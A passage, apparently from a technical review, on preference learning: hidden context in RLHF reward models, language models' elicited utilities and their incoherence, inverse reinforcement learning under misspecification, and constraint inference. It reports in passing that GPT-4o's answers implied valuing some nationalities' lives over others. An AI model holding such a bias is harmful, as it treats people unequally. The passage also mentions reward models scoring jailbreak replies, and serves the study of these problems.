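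Adding an option can reverse the Borda count's ranking of two others, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. Suppose the new option, C, is one that everyone finds slightly worse than B, so that the majority ranks A over B over C and the minority ranks B over C over A. A still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, against 60% for A, so the fitted model now puts B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from voting theory, since the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

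It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the majority in this example claims to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and C's rises to only 50%, so A comes first again.

With all three options and honest answers, the fit ranks B first, as mean utility does. But it still ranks A above C, although A's mean utility is 0.6 and C's is nearly 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that uses only comparisons will, for some population, rank options differently from mean utility. The rankings do match if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Mean utility may not be the right target, however, since it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences.

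Distributional preference learning addresses hidden context by estimating a range of utilities for each option. One version gives each option a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. Hidden context matters for the options with a wide spread. A cautious developer can then rank options by the low end of their ranges.

They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models' training data did not include which criterion was used for each comparison. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot, and how often it matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness.

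| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (list of scores), all data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, ranking by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking roughly halves the standard model's error but lowers helpfulness by two percentage points. The team scored existing replies and did not train a chatbot on the result. The method is also better at detecting disagreement than at measuring how much is at stake. A wide spread for B would show that people differ about it, but comparisons alone would not reveal that the minority values it at 10.

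Later methods go further and learn several reward functions, one for each type of annotator or even for each user. In a mixture model, type k makes up a share w_k of the choosers and has its own utilities u_k, so that

P(a over b) = Σ w_k logistic(u_k(a) − u_k(b)).

Several answers from each person can separate the two groups in the example, because those who choose A over B also choose A over C, and the rest do neither. A single answer from each person about A and B is not enough. Even after separating the groups, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each.

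### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have also turned these methods on AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models pairs of them and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put most questions ten times in each order. To the answers they fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry model in which the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance s²:

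P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[s²(x) + s²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the same formula as in the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning.

The more capable a language model was, the better a single set of utilities predicted its held-out answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed preference cycles, compared with the 25% that random choice would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some of the values were alarming. They fitted utility curves to different numbers of lives and calculated that the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

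One objection is that such answers reflect the questionnaire. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether surveys of language models' cultural values give stable results across survey designs, whether a model's views on a few issues predict its views on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They report significant limitations. Other researchers have found that answers change with the order of the options and the form of the question.

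Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of this. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, placed them inside long software logs, added typing errors and renamed the options. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, but the checks covered only GPT-4o and its smaller version.

They interpret order effects as expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. But it chose the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when it was 1,000. Averaging over the two orders treats "always A" as an even split, which made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting other answers. The car example is persuasive because the amount of money varies. With only one amount, an observer could not distinguish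 real indifference from a habit of answering "A".

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, apply this kind of variation systematically. They took 100 outcomes from the same list, wrote three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements. This gave 3,000 curves, each tracking how often the versions of one outcome beat one statement. If a model's preferences are coherent, an outcome should never win less often after it improves. For GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, only 41.3% of the curves passed this test, rising to 58.6% when the model reasoned before answering. The mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not consistently rise with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven points fails a curve. Even so, these results weaken the earlier claim,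 because a utility function can predict held-out pairs from a fixed list without extending to slightly altered outcomes.

The inconsistencies may also have a structure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models about every pair among 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a runaway car, 50 cities and 50 isotopes. They used a condition that holds whenever choices come from one ordering plus noise of the same kind for every option. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must beat c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the courier's case, if the park beats the canal 71% of the time and the canal beats the market 75%, the park must beat the market at least 75% of the time.

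The models violated this condition in nearly all cases, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can violate the condition, because it gives each outcome its own variance, but it cannot produce a cycle like this one.

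Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of orderings, which predicted held-out answers better than a single ordering did. For the runaway car, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for human respondents. They suggest that a language model contains a "parliament" of perspectives from the many people who wrote its training text. Some of their results fit this suggestion poorly. In about a quarter of the combinations of model and task, one ordering was enough. In others, several orderings appeared in answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, where patchy knowledge seems a more likely cause than differing values. They mention that comparisons along several dimensions and correlated noise could also cause cycles.

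These inconsistencies matter in practice when a language model stands in for a person. For example, some systems have a language model turn a user's description of what she wants into numerical scores for an optimiser. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that one stable utility in dollars cannot reproduce such scores.

### From answers to other behaviour

Instead of giving a language model a questionnaire, an observer could apply IRL to the text it writes, treating the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) use this idea for training in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They recast the method behind IQ-Learn as ordinary next-word prediction with an added temporal-difference term, and obtain a reward function for text along with the trained model.

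Inferring the goals of a finished model would be much harder. The log-probability of each next word is already a reward function that fits the model's behavior perfectly, as the log-probability of each action is for any policy. If rewards are not discounted and nothing of value follows a reply, every other reward function that fits ranks complete replies to a prompt in the same order as their probabilities. We would therefore learn from the inferred reward only which replies are likely.

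Another approach is to measure preferences in one setting and look for them in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models fifteen economic choice tasks and compares the preferences revealed by their choices with those inferred from strategic games. It models behaviour in the choice tasks as softmax plus a fixed chance of a random answer, so that it can estimate errors separately from preferences.

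In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) test whether language models' measured preferences motivate their work. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models and again found coherent utilities, which predicted 94.4% of held-out answers. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate texts from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

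A panel of other language models compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing what each prompt had promised. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the promise made no detectable difference. The tasks did leave room for better work, because adding a plain appeal to try hard produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without it. The models also took some account of what the sponsor would fund, since their work for openly harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons against work from prompts that named no cause.

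The experiment covers only the quality of written work, and preferences might still guide a model choosing between actions. In the earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues, the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But those questions asked the model to state a choice, so they are closer to the original questionnaire than to the writing tasks.

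## What happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong

Every method so far assumes some link between an agent's preferences and its actions. It would be convenient to learn this link from the behaviour too, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot supply it. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and at least three pairs of planner and reward fit the courier's trips:

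- He plans sensibly and dislikes the market. The market is worth 2 units less than the park, and his planner is softmax choice.
- He plans perversely and loves the market. The market is worth 2 units more than the park, but his planner favours whatever is worse for him.
- He doesn't care which road he takes and has a habit of turning to the park. His planner returns the 88–12 split whatever the reward.

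A helpful friend would keep the first courier out of the market, send the second through it and leave the third alone. Watching the courier in more towns does not remove the problem, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward does not change his choices in any town.

### Why simplicity does not select the right explanation

An observer might choose the simplest explanation, since the perverse courier sounds contrived and the habitual one seems to need a separate habit for every corner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together.

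If the true pair of planner and reward takes 10,000 lines of code, running that code produces the courier's behaviour. The habitual courier can then be described in a few more lines, which tell a planner to ignore its reward and copy that behaviour. The perverse courier needs only two more minus signs. Both wrong explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the true one, so simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer the true one. A wrong explanation can even be shorter, because a program that only has to reproduce the behaviour need not record which parts of it come from wants and which from mistakes.

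People are not arbitrary planners, though, and it may be enough to make the modest assumption that in every state the courier takes each action sometimes and the best action most often. This rules out the perverse courier, and also the habitual one, because he would have to divide his trips equally between two equally good roads. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who models such an agent with softmax over ordinary action values finds the correct optimal policies, even if the agent's choices do not follow the softmax formula.

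This guarantee is useful, but it shows only that the park is better, not by how much. The assumption also has to hold in every state, including those where people tend to make mistakes. If the courier would enjoy the market more but avoids it because he wrongly expects a jam, the observer wrongly concludes that he prefers the park.

His behaviour cannot confirm the assumption either. If he complains about the market, the complaint is also behaviour, and it is evidence of dislike only if we assume that people usually complain about things they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but they claim that the observer has to bring them from outside the data.

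### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate cite evidence that data from people differ detectably from data simulated with the usual behavioural models. It therefore matters how far the assumed model can be from the truth before the inferred reward becomes useless.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a precise definition. An assumed model is robust to a different, true model, up to an error ε, if four conditions hold:

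- Whatever the true reward is, the reward that the observer infers from the agent's real behaviour lies within a distance ε of it.
- The same is true when the assumed model is correct.
- The assumed model can explain every policy that the true model could produce.
- The two models really do differ.

The distance between two rewards is computed by removing the parts that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and scaling what is left to a standard size. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. If all the courier's other rewards are zero, market rewards of −2 and −4 are at distance 0, and market rewards of −2 and +2 are at distance 1.

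Their 2023 paper required the inferred reward to give exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, or exactly the same ranking of all policies. The table shows the results under this all-or-nothing standard when the discount factor and transition probabilities are correct.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
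| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Softmax over ordinary action values | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

A wrong temperature multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But an observer can still go wrong by comparing the size of those rewards with something measured separately. If the assumed temperature doubles the courier's apparent dislike of the market from 2 units to 4, the observer wrongly concludes that a bonus worth 3 units could not make the market the better road.

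The guarantee also requires the temperature to be the same in every state. Consider a courier who makes two trips a day and prefers the park to the market by 2 units on both. He is tired in the afternoon, which raises his temperature from 1 to 2, so he goes through the park on 88% of mornings but 73% of afternoons. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 throughout infers a gap of 2 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon. The observer still identifies the best policy, but wrongly concludes that crossing the market is worse in the morning than in the afternoon, when the courier minds both equally.

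### Small errors in the discount factor, the transitions and the policy

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can reach about 0.5 or more, which they consider very large. The result holds for perfectly optimal agents and for both softmax models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They proved the same for small errors in the transition probabilities.

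A small error in the discount factor can do so much harm because rewards at successive steps can almost cancel. Say the courier's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. One candidate reward gives him +908 for turning into the market road and −1,000 for crossing the market a step later. At 0.91 the total is 908 − 910 = −2, so this candidate perfectly fits his trips, which avoid the market. At the true factor of 0.90 the total is 908 − 900 = +8, which makes the market the better road.

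Capping the candidate rewards limits the damage, as with the extreme rewards for jams in the earlier example. If rewards lie between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of a reward one step away by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays among the candidates.

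Even with ordinary rewards, a small error in the discount factor matters when the delay is long. If the courier trains for a licence whose reward comes 100 weeks later, that reward counts for 0.37 of its value at a weekly discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.13 at 0.98. Someone who assumes the wrong one of these would misjudge how much he values the licence by a factor of nearly 3. Estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an error of this size is quite possible.

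Small errors in the observed policy matter too, whether they come from a slightly wrong model or from a limited number of trips. Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model is robust to such errors only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. Models in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including both softmax models, never meet this condition.

For example, a courier who prefers the park by 0.01 units takes it on 50.25% of trips, and one who prefers the market by 0.01 takes the park on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. For the courier with the 88–12 split, the same error moves the estimated gap only from 1.99 to about 1.95 or 2.04. The theorem requires robustness for every possible reward, so the result depends on the near-even cases. The preference in these cases is not always trivial, because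 a courier who prefers the park by 2 units but chooses at a temperature of 200 also takes it on 50.25% of trips.

### Biases, missing options and wrong maps

These theorems show how bad the errors can be. Experiments with simulated or real demonstrators give some idea of how bad they usually are. Chan and colleagues (2021) ran IRL with many models of human bias from psychology. Skalse and Abate report that a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors fell as the model became more accurate.

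Short-sightedness is a simple example. The market road begins with a climb that gives the courier a reward of −3, and crossing the market one step later gives him 4. A patient courier with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the road at −3 + 3.6 = 0.6. This courier's factor is 0.25, so he values the road at −2 and takes it on 12 trips in 100. If the observer knows the reward for the climb but assumes a factor of 0.9, the inferred reward for crossing the market is about 1.1 instead of 4. With an assumed factor of 0.5, it is 2, which is closer but still too low.

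Other researchers have built particular biases into the behavioural model. Evans and colleagues (2016) model agents who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. Singh and colleagues (2018) model agents who are sensitive to risk. In each case, the observer must still know which kind of bias the agent has.

Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied errors about which options the agent had, and found that some are catastrophic. If a barrier closes the courier's market road on 76 days in 100 and he chooses evenly on the other 24, he makes 88 trips through the park and 12 through the market. An observer who doesn't know about the barrier infers that he prefers the park by 2 units, when he has no preference. If the road is open on only 15 days and he takes it on 12 of them, he produces the same record but prefers the market by ln(12/3), or about 1.4 units.

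The observer may also be wrong about the consequences of an action. If the market jams on two days in ten and the courier loses 10 units in each jam, he expects to lose 2 units a day there on average. An observer who doesn't know about the jams will mistake this expected loss for a dislike of the market. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied such errors and proposed an algorithm that reduces their effect.

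An observer might also try to learn the bias from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, and concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties. In principle, learning them separately can avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result if the reward is known for some of the data. A courier who enters a race with a cash prize presumably wants to win, so his mistakes in the race show how he plans. The observer can then use that knowledge to interpret his ordinary trips, although he may plan more carefully when there is a prize.

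### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

A false belief can produce the same trips as a taste. Let a jam at the market cost the courier 4 units, let q be the probability he assigns to a jam, and let d be his dislike of the market itself. His 2-unit preference for the park then requires

d + 4q = 2.

The courier may dislike the market by 2 units and expect no jams, or have no feelings about it and expect a jam half the time. He may even like it by 2 units and be certain of a jam. If the market jams on one day in ten, an observer who assumes rational expectations sets q, the courier's expected probability of a jam, to 0.1 and infers a dislike of 1.6 units. If the courier actually expects a jam half the time, he has no feelings about the market, and the observer has mistaken his excessive fear of jams for dislike.

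Larger problems have far more unknowns than observations. With 10 states and two actions in each, a policy consists of 10 independent numbers, while the rewards take 20, the agent's beliefs about transitions take 180, and the discount factor adds one more. Rawat and Rust point out that behaviour cannot determine all of these unknowns without further restrictions, such as a known reward.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), the tennis study mentioned earlier, models a server whose reward is winning the service game. The server aims to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance of then winning the rally. Both chances can depend on the score and the directions of the last two first serves. The team analysed ten pairings of elite male players on hard courts, with 1,050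 to 2,372 serves per pairing.

They first estimated the real chances from point outcomes and then calculated the best way to serve. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic. They estimated that he could have won about 92% by choosing the best serve directions, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. Small mistakes add up in tennis because raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

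The team then searched for beliefs under which the servers' actual choices would be close to optimal, fitting them jointly to serve directions and point outcomes. The beliefs they inferred depended on how far ahead they assumed a server plans. If Nadal plans for the whole service game, his serves to Roger Federer imply beliefs under which he would win only 64% of these games, but he won 79%. If he plans only to the end of the current point, the implied win rate is 81%, which is statistically compatible with the actual rate.

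A model in which servers plan to the end of the point best described four of the ten pairings, by a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. A model in which they consider only the current serve was best for three pairings, and one in which they plan for the whole game was best for one. A purely descriptive model was best for the other two. Given the beliefs inferred by assuming that servers plan to the end of the point, most servers chose almost as well as they could. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute most of the lost games to mistaken beliefs rather than an inability to optimise.

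This conclusion is less secure than it may seem given that the reward is known. The researchers still had to compare different planners, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The reward may also be incomplete. A player who enjoys hitting a spectacular serve might accept a slightly lower chance of winning, and this would appear in the model as a false belief.

However, in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million tennis serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory of equilibrium play very closely. Under that theory, every direction a server uses wins equally often, so he would gain nothing by changing the mix.

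Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the effect of recent serves, which earlier tests left out. They can reject equal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings when they include this effect, but in only two when they leave it out. Yet for most pairings they find no clear evidence that recent serves change the outcomes of later ones, only that they change where the server aims. The case for false beliefs therefore depends heavily on how the researchers model earlier serves.

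### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

With several demonstrators, an observer can make assumptions about how good each one is instead of describing how each one makes mistakes. Some methods estimate a separate noise level for each demonstrator. Others look for a reward that reproduces a given ranking of the demonstrations, which can let a machine outperform the best demonstration. A ranking doesn't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but have different strengths, such as two couriers who each know a different half of the town.

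*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps the reward functions that satisfy all the limits. Suppose two couriers have the same preferences. One always goes through the park and loses at most 0.1 units of reward per trip by doing so, and the other always goes through the market and loses at most 0.3. The market is then at most 0.1 units better than the park, and the park is at most 0.3 units better than the market.

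Adding a demonstrator can narrow the set but never widen it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator must narrow it if he spends enough of his time, relative to the limit on his losses, on state-action pairs that nobody has yet visited. They scale the rewards so that none is negative and they sum to 1. If the earlier demonstrators covered four pairs and the new one spends half his time on other pairs, he must narrow the set when the limit is below 0.5/4 = 0.125.

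Kim and colleagues also give two guarantees about how close the remaining rewards come to explaining an unobserved optimal demonstrator. The set of remaining rewards is accurate if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits on their losses are small. Even without a near-optimal demonstrator, the set can be accurate if the demonstrations are broad enough to reveal which rewards are wrong and the limits are close to the actual losses. In some constructed cases, the methods based on noise levels or rankings keep a fixed error even when the bound on the new method's error is arbitrarily small. They report that their method also outperformed its competitors in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model.

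Upper limits alone cannot exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, so the method needs another rule for choosing a reward from the set. It also depends on the limits being true. In the example with two couriers, suppose the market is really 0.2 units better than the park. The courier who always takes the park then loses 0.2 per trip, so the stated limit of 0.1 removes the true reward from the set, and adding more couriers cannot restore it. A limit that is too loose is safer but rules out fewer rewards. To set a good limit, the observer has to know roughly how well each courier serves his own preferences before learning those preferences.

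## Inferring the constraints one agent obeys

An agent that never takes a road may be obeying a rule against it. The methods described so far would instead explain this by a low reward or some kind of error. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is used to infer such rules, usually by treating the agent's reward function as known and inferring only the constraint. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), researchers fix the reward because many combinations of a reward and a constraint can explain the same demonstrations.

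An observer who knows the agent's reward can work out what the agent would have done without constraints. Suppose the courier cares only about time, and the market road saves him time worth 2 units. If the market were allowed, a courier who chooses by softmax at temperature 1 would go through the park on 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, of his trips. If it were forbidden, he would go through the park every time. A single park trip therefore favours "market forbidden" over "market allowed" by about 8.4 to 1, and three in a row favour it by about 590 to 1.

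The observer has to weigh these odds against how common bans are. If only one square in 100 is closed to carts, the probability that the market is closed rises from 1% to 8% after one park trip, 42% after two and 86% after three.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much reward the agent gives up. If the park road were faster by 2 units, an unconstrained courier would take it on 88% of trips anyway, so each park trip would favour a ban by only 1.14 to 1. About 17 such trips would provide as much evidence as one park trip in the original case.

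An error in the reward can also lead the observer to infer a ban that doesn't exist. Suppose the market is open, but going through the park gives the courier 4 units of reward that the observer left out. There is then a 68% chance that his first three trips all go through the park, and if they do, the observer would calculate odds of 590 to 1 in favor of a ban.

### Choosing the most likely bans

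Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to many possible bans. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature. In a deterministic environment, a maximum-entropy agent follows a trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. A ban removes trajectories from Z, which makes all the remaining ones more likely in the same proportion. The ban that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated trajectory.

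Suppose the courier can take any of four roads and the observer has seen three trips, all through the park. The table shows the probability of each road as bans are added.

| Road | Value | No ban | Market banned | Market and canal banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 2 | 66% | – | – |
| Canal | 1 | 24% | 72% | – |
| Park | 0 | 9% | 27% | 95% |
| Hill | −3 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 5% |

The algorithm first bans the market, which removes 66% of the probability, and then the canal road, which removes 72% of what is left. Banning the hill road as well would make the park trips certain, but the courier would hardly ever use that road anyway.

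Scobee and Sastry decide when to stop using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. When every demonstration follows the same road, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of that road's predicted probability. Here it falls from 2.41 to 1.33 and then to 0.05. Banning the hill road could reduce it by only 0.05 more, less than the threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, so the algorithm stops. The divergence does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the same threshold applies to three trips as to three thousand, although three trips are much weaker evidence.

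Adding one ban at a time avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the best combination. Bans chosen this way always remove at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 cells with 100 demonstrations. All the bans it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would rarely have made that move even without the ban. Lower thresholds and smaller sets of demonstrations produced more false bans.

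They also applied it to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had already learned a reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so the inferred constraints represented what had changed. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room but missed some of its cells and inferred three false constraints.

The method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single violation in 100 trips rules out the true constraint. The formula for P(ξ) is also exact only in deterministic environments. McPherson and colleagues (2021) later used causal entropy to extend the approach to environments with random transitions.

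### Learning a cost function

A robot's joint angles and speeds form a continuous space, so nobody can list all the states that might be forbidden. Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a neural network φ(s, a), which gives each action in each state a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The cost of an action is 1 − φ(s, a). Training alternates between two steps:

1. Use constrained reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high reward while keeping the current cost low.
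2. Compare this policy's trajectories with the expert's, and adjust φ to make the expert's more likely.

The second step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood. For each demonstration this is

Σ ∇ ln φ along the expert's trajectory − the expected Σ ∇ ln φ along the policy's trajectories.

The algorithm raises φ in places the expert visits more often than the policy does, and lowers it in places the policy visits more often. If the courier never crosses the market but the initial policy crosses it on 88% of trips, φ(market) falls, and the next policy crosses it less often. The algorithm repeats this until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

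This step maximises a likelihood in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R) times the product of φ along it. A value of φ between 0 and 1 therefore has the same effect as subtracting −ln φ from the reward, and only φ = 0 represents an actual ban. For example, φ(market) = 0.018 amounts to a penalty of 4 units, which turns the courier's gain of 2 into a loss of 2 and gives the familiar 88–12 split.

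*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares four versions of the loop. The first trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. The second, modelled on GAIL, adds ln φ to the reward instead of using constrained reinforcement learning. The third is the maximum-entropy method of Malik and colleagues. The fourth, which the paper introduces, is a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over φ for each state and action. The policy must satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where data are scarce.

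The benchmark has five simulated robots that must not move past a certain point, although they could earn more reward beyond it. In two other environments, a car drives among traffic recorded on German motorways. It must stay below 40 metres per second in one and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the learned policy broke the true constraint, followed by the average reward the policy collected without breaking it.

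| Environment | Classifier | Adversarial | Maximum entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47% / 870 | 0% / 3,480 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 58% / 5.7 | 100% / 0.9 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 49 | 0% / 28 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 84% / 141 | 42% / 578 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 33% / −0.3 | 14% / −19.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
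| Motorway, distance | 33% / 3.8 | 19% / −17.0 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

The Bayesian method earned the most reward in four of the seven environments. The adversarial method broke the motorway constraints least often, but its low rewards show that it drove badly. None of the methods was close to safe enough for a real motorway, since even the lowest violation rates for those constraints were 14% and 19%.

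These tests are also easier than real use because Liu and colleagues trained artificial experts on constraints they had chosen themselves, since nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. When they added demonstrations that broke the constraint, the learned policies broke it more often. The maximum-entropy method did best, but its performance dropped sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. Moderate random noise in the robots' movements did little harm and sometimes led to stricter, safer constraints.

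A distribution over constraints lets a developer choose how cautious to be. Suppose a delivery robot may enter only places that are at least 95% likely to be open. In the example where one square in 100 is closed, the robot would stay out of the market after a single park trip, because that trip leaves an 8% probability of a ban. Subramanian and colleagues (2024) developed a confidence-aware method, one of several that account for uncertainty to reduce the risk of violations.

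### Constraints from optimality conditions

Control engineers infer constraints from the slope of the reward. Suppose the courier's reward for driving at speed v is 10v − v²/10, which is highest at 50 kilometres per hour, but he always drives at exactly 30. At that speed the slope is 10 − 30/5 = 4, so he would gain by going faster. If he drives optimally, some constraint must be preventing him from doing so.

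The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions state this in general. For a constraint c(v) ≤ 0 and a reward r(v), an optimal choice requires a multiplier λ such that

- c(v) ≤ 0 and λ ≥ 0,
- λ c(v) = 0, so λ can be positive only at the limit,
- r′(v) = λ c′(v).

A speed limit of 30, written c(v) = v − 30, satisfies all of them with λ = 4. One precise observation is enough to locate the limit, whereas a method based on frequencies needs several. However, this inference relies on a strong assumption of optimality. If a courier drove at 30 out of habit, the slope would be the same, and the observer would wrongly infer a speed limit.

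Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply these conditions to robots whose dynamics the observer doesn't know. They first fit a model of the dynamics to the expert's demonstrations. When they knew the form of the constraint and only had to find one number, a single demonstration was often enough. The true limit was −3 for both the half-cheetah and the ant. They recovered −2.98 for the half-cheetah but −2.05 for the ant, an error they link to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

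When the constraint's form is unknown, they represent it with a neural network and generate evidence of what is forbidden without any robot having to break the constraint. Their program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the expert's actions slightly, and predicts where each variation would lead. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert did, including the reward the robot could expect to earn afterwards. The network then learns to assign these variations a positive constraint value, which means a violation. An optimal expert would have taken any better path that was allowed, so a better path he didn't take must break the constraint somewhere.

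Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ICSDICE, a constraint-learning method by Quan and colleagues (2024) that also uses a second dataset, which may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, as a share of the two areas combined, averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced the number of steps that violated the constraint by 35% to 97%. With one version of the ant robot, violations fell from 88 to 3 steps in 1,000, while the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

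The guarantee behind the variations holds only if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. Zhang and colleagues do not expect either condition to hold exactly in practice. If the expert overlooked a better path, the program would mark that path as forbidden.

### Rules about the order of events

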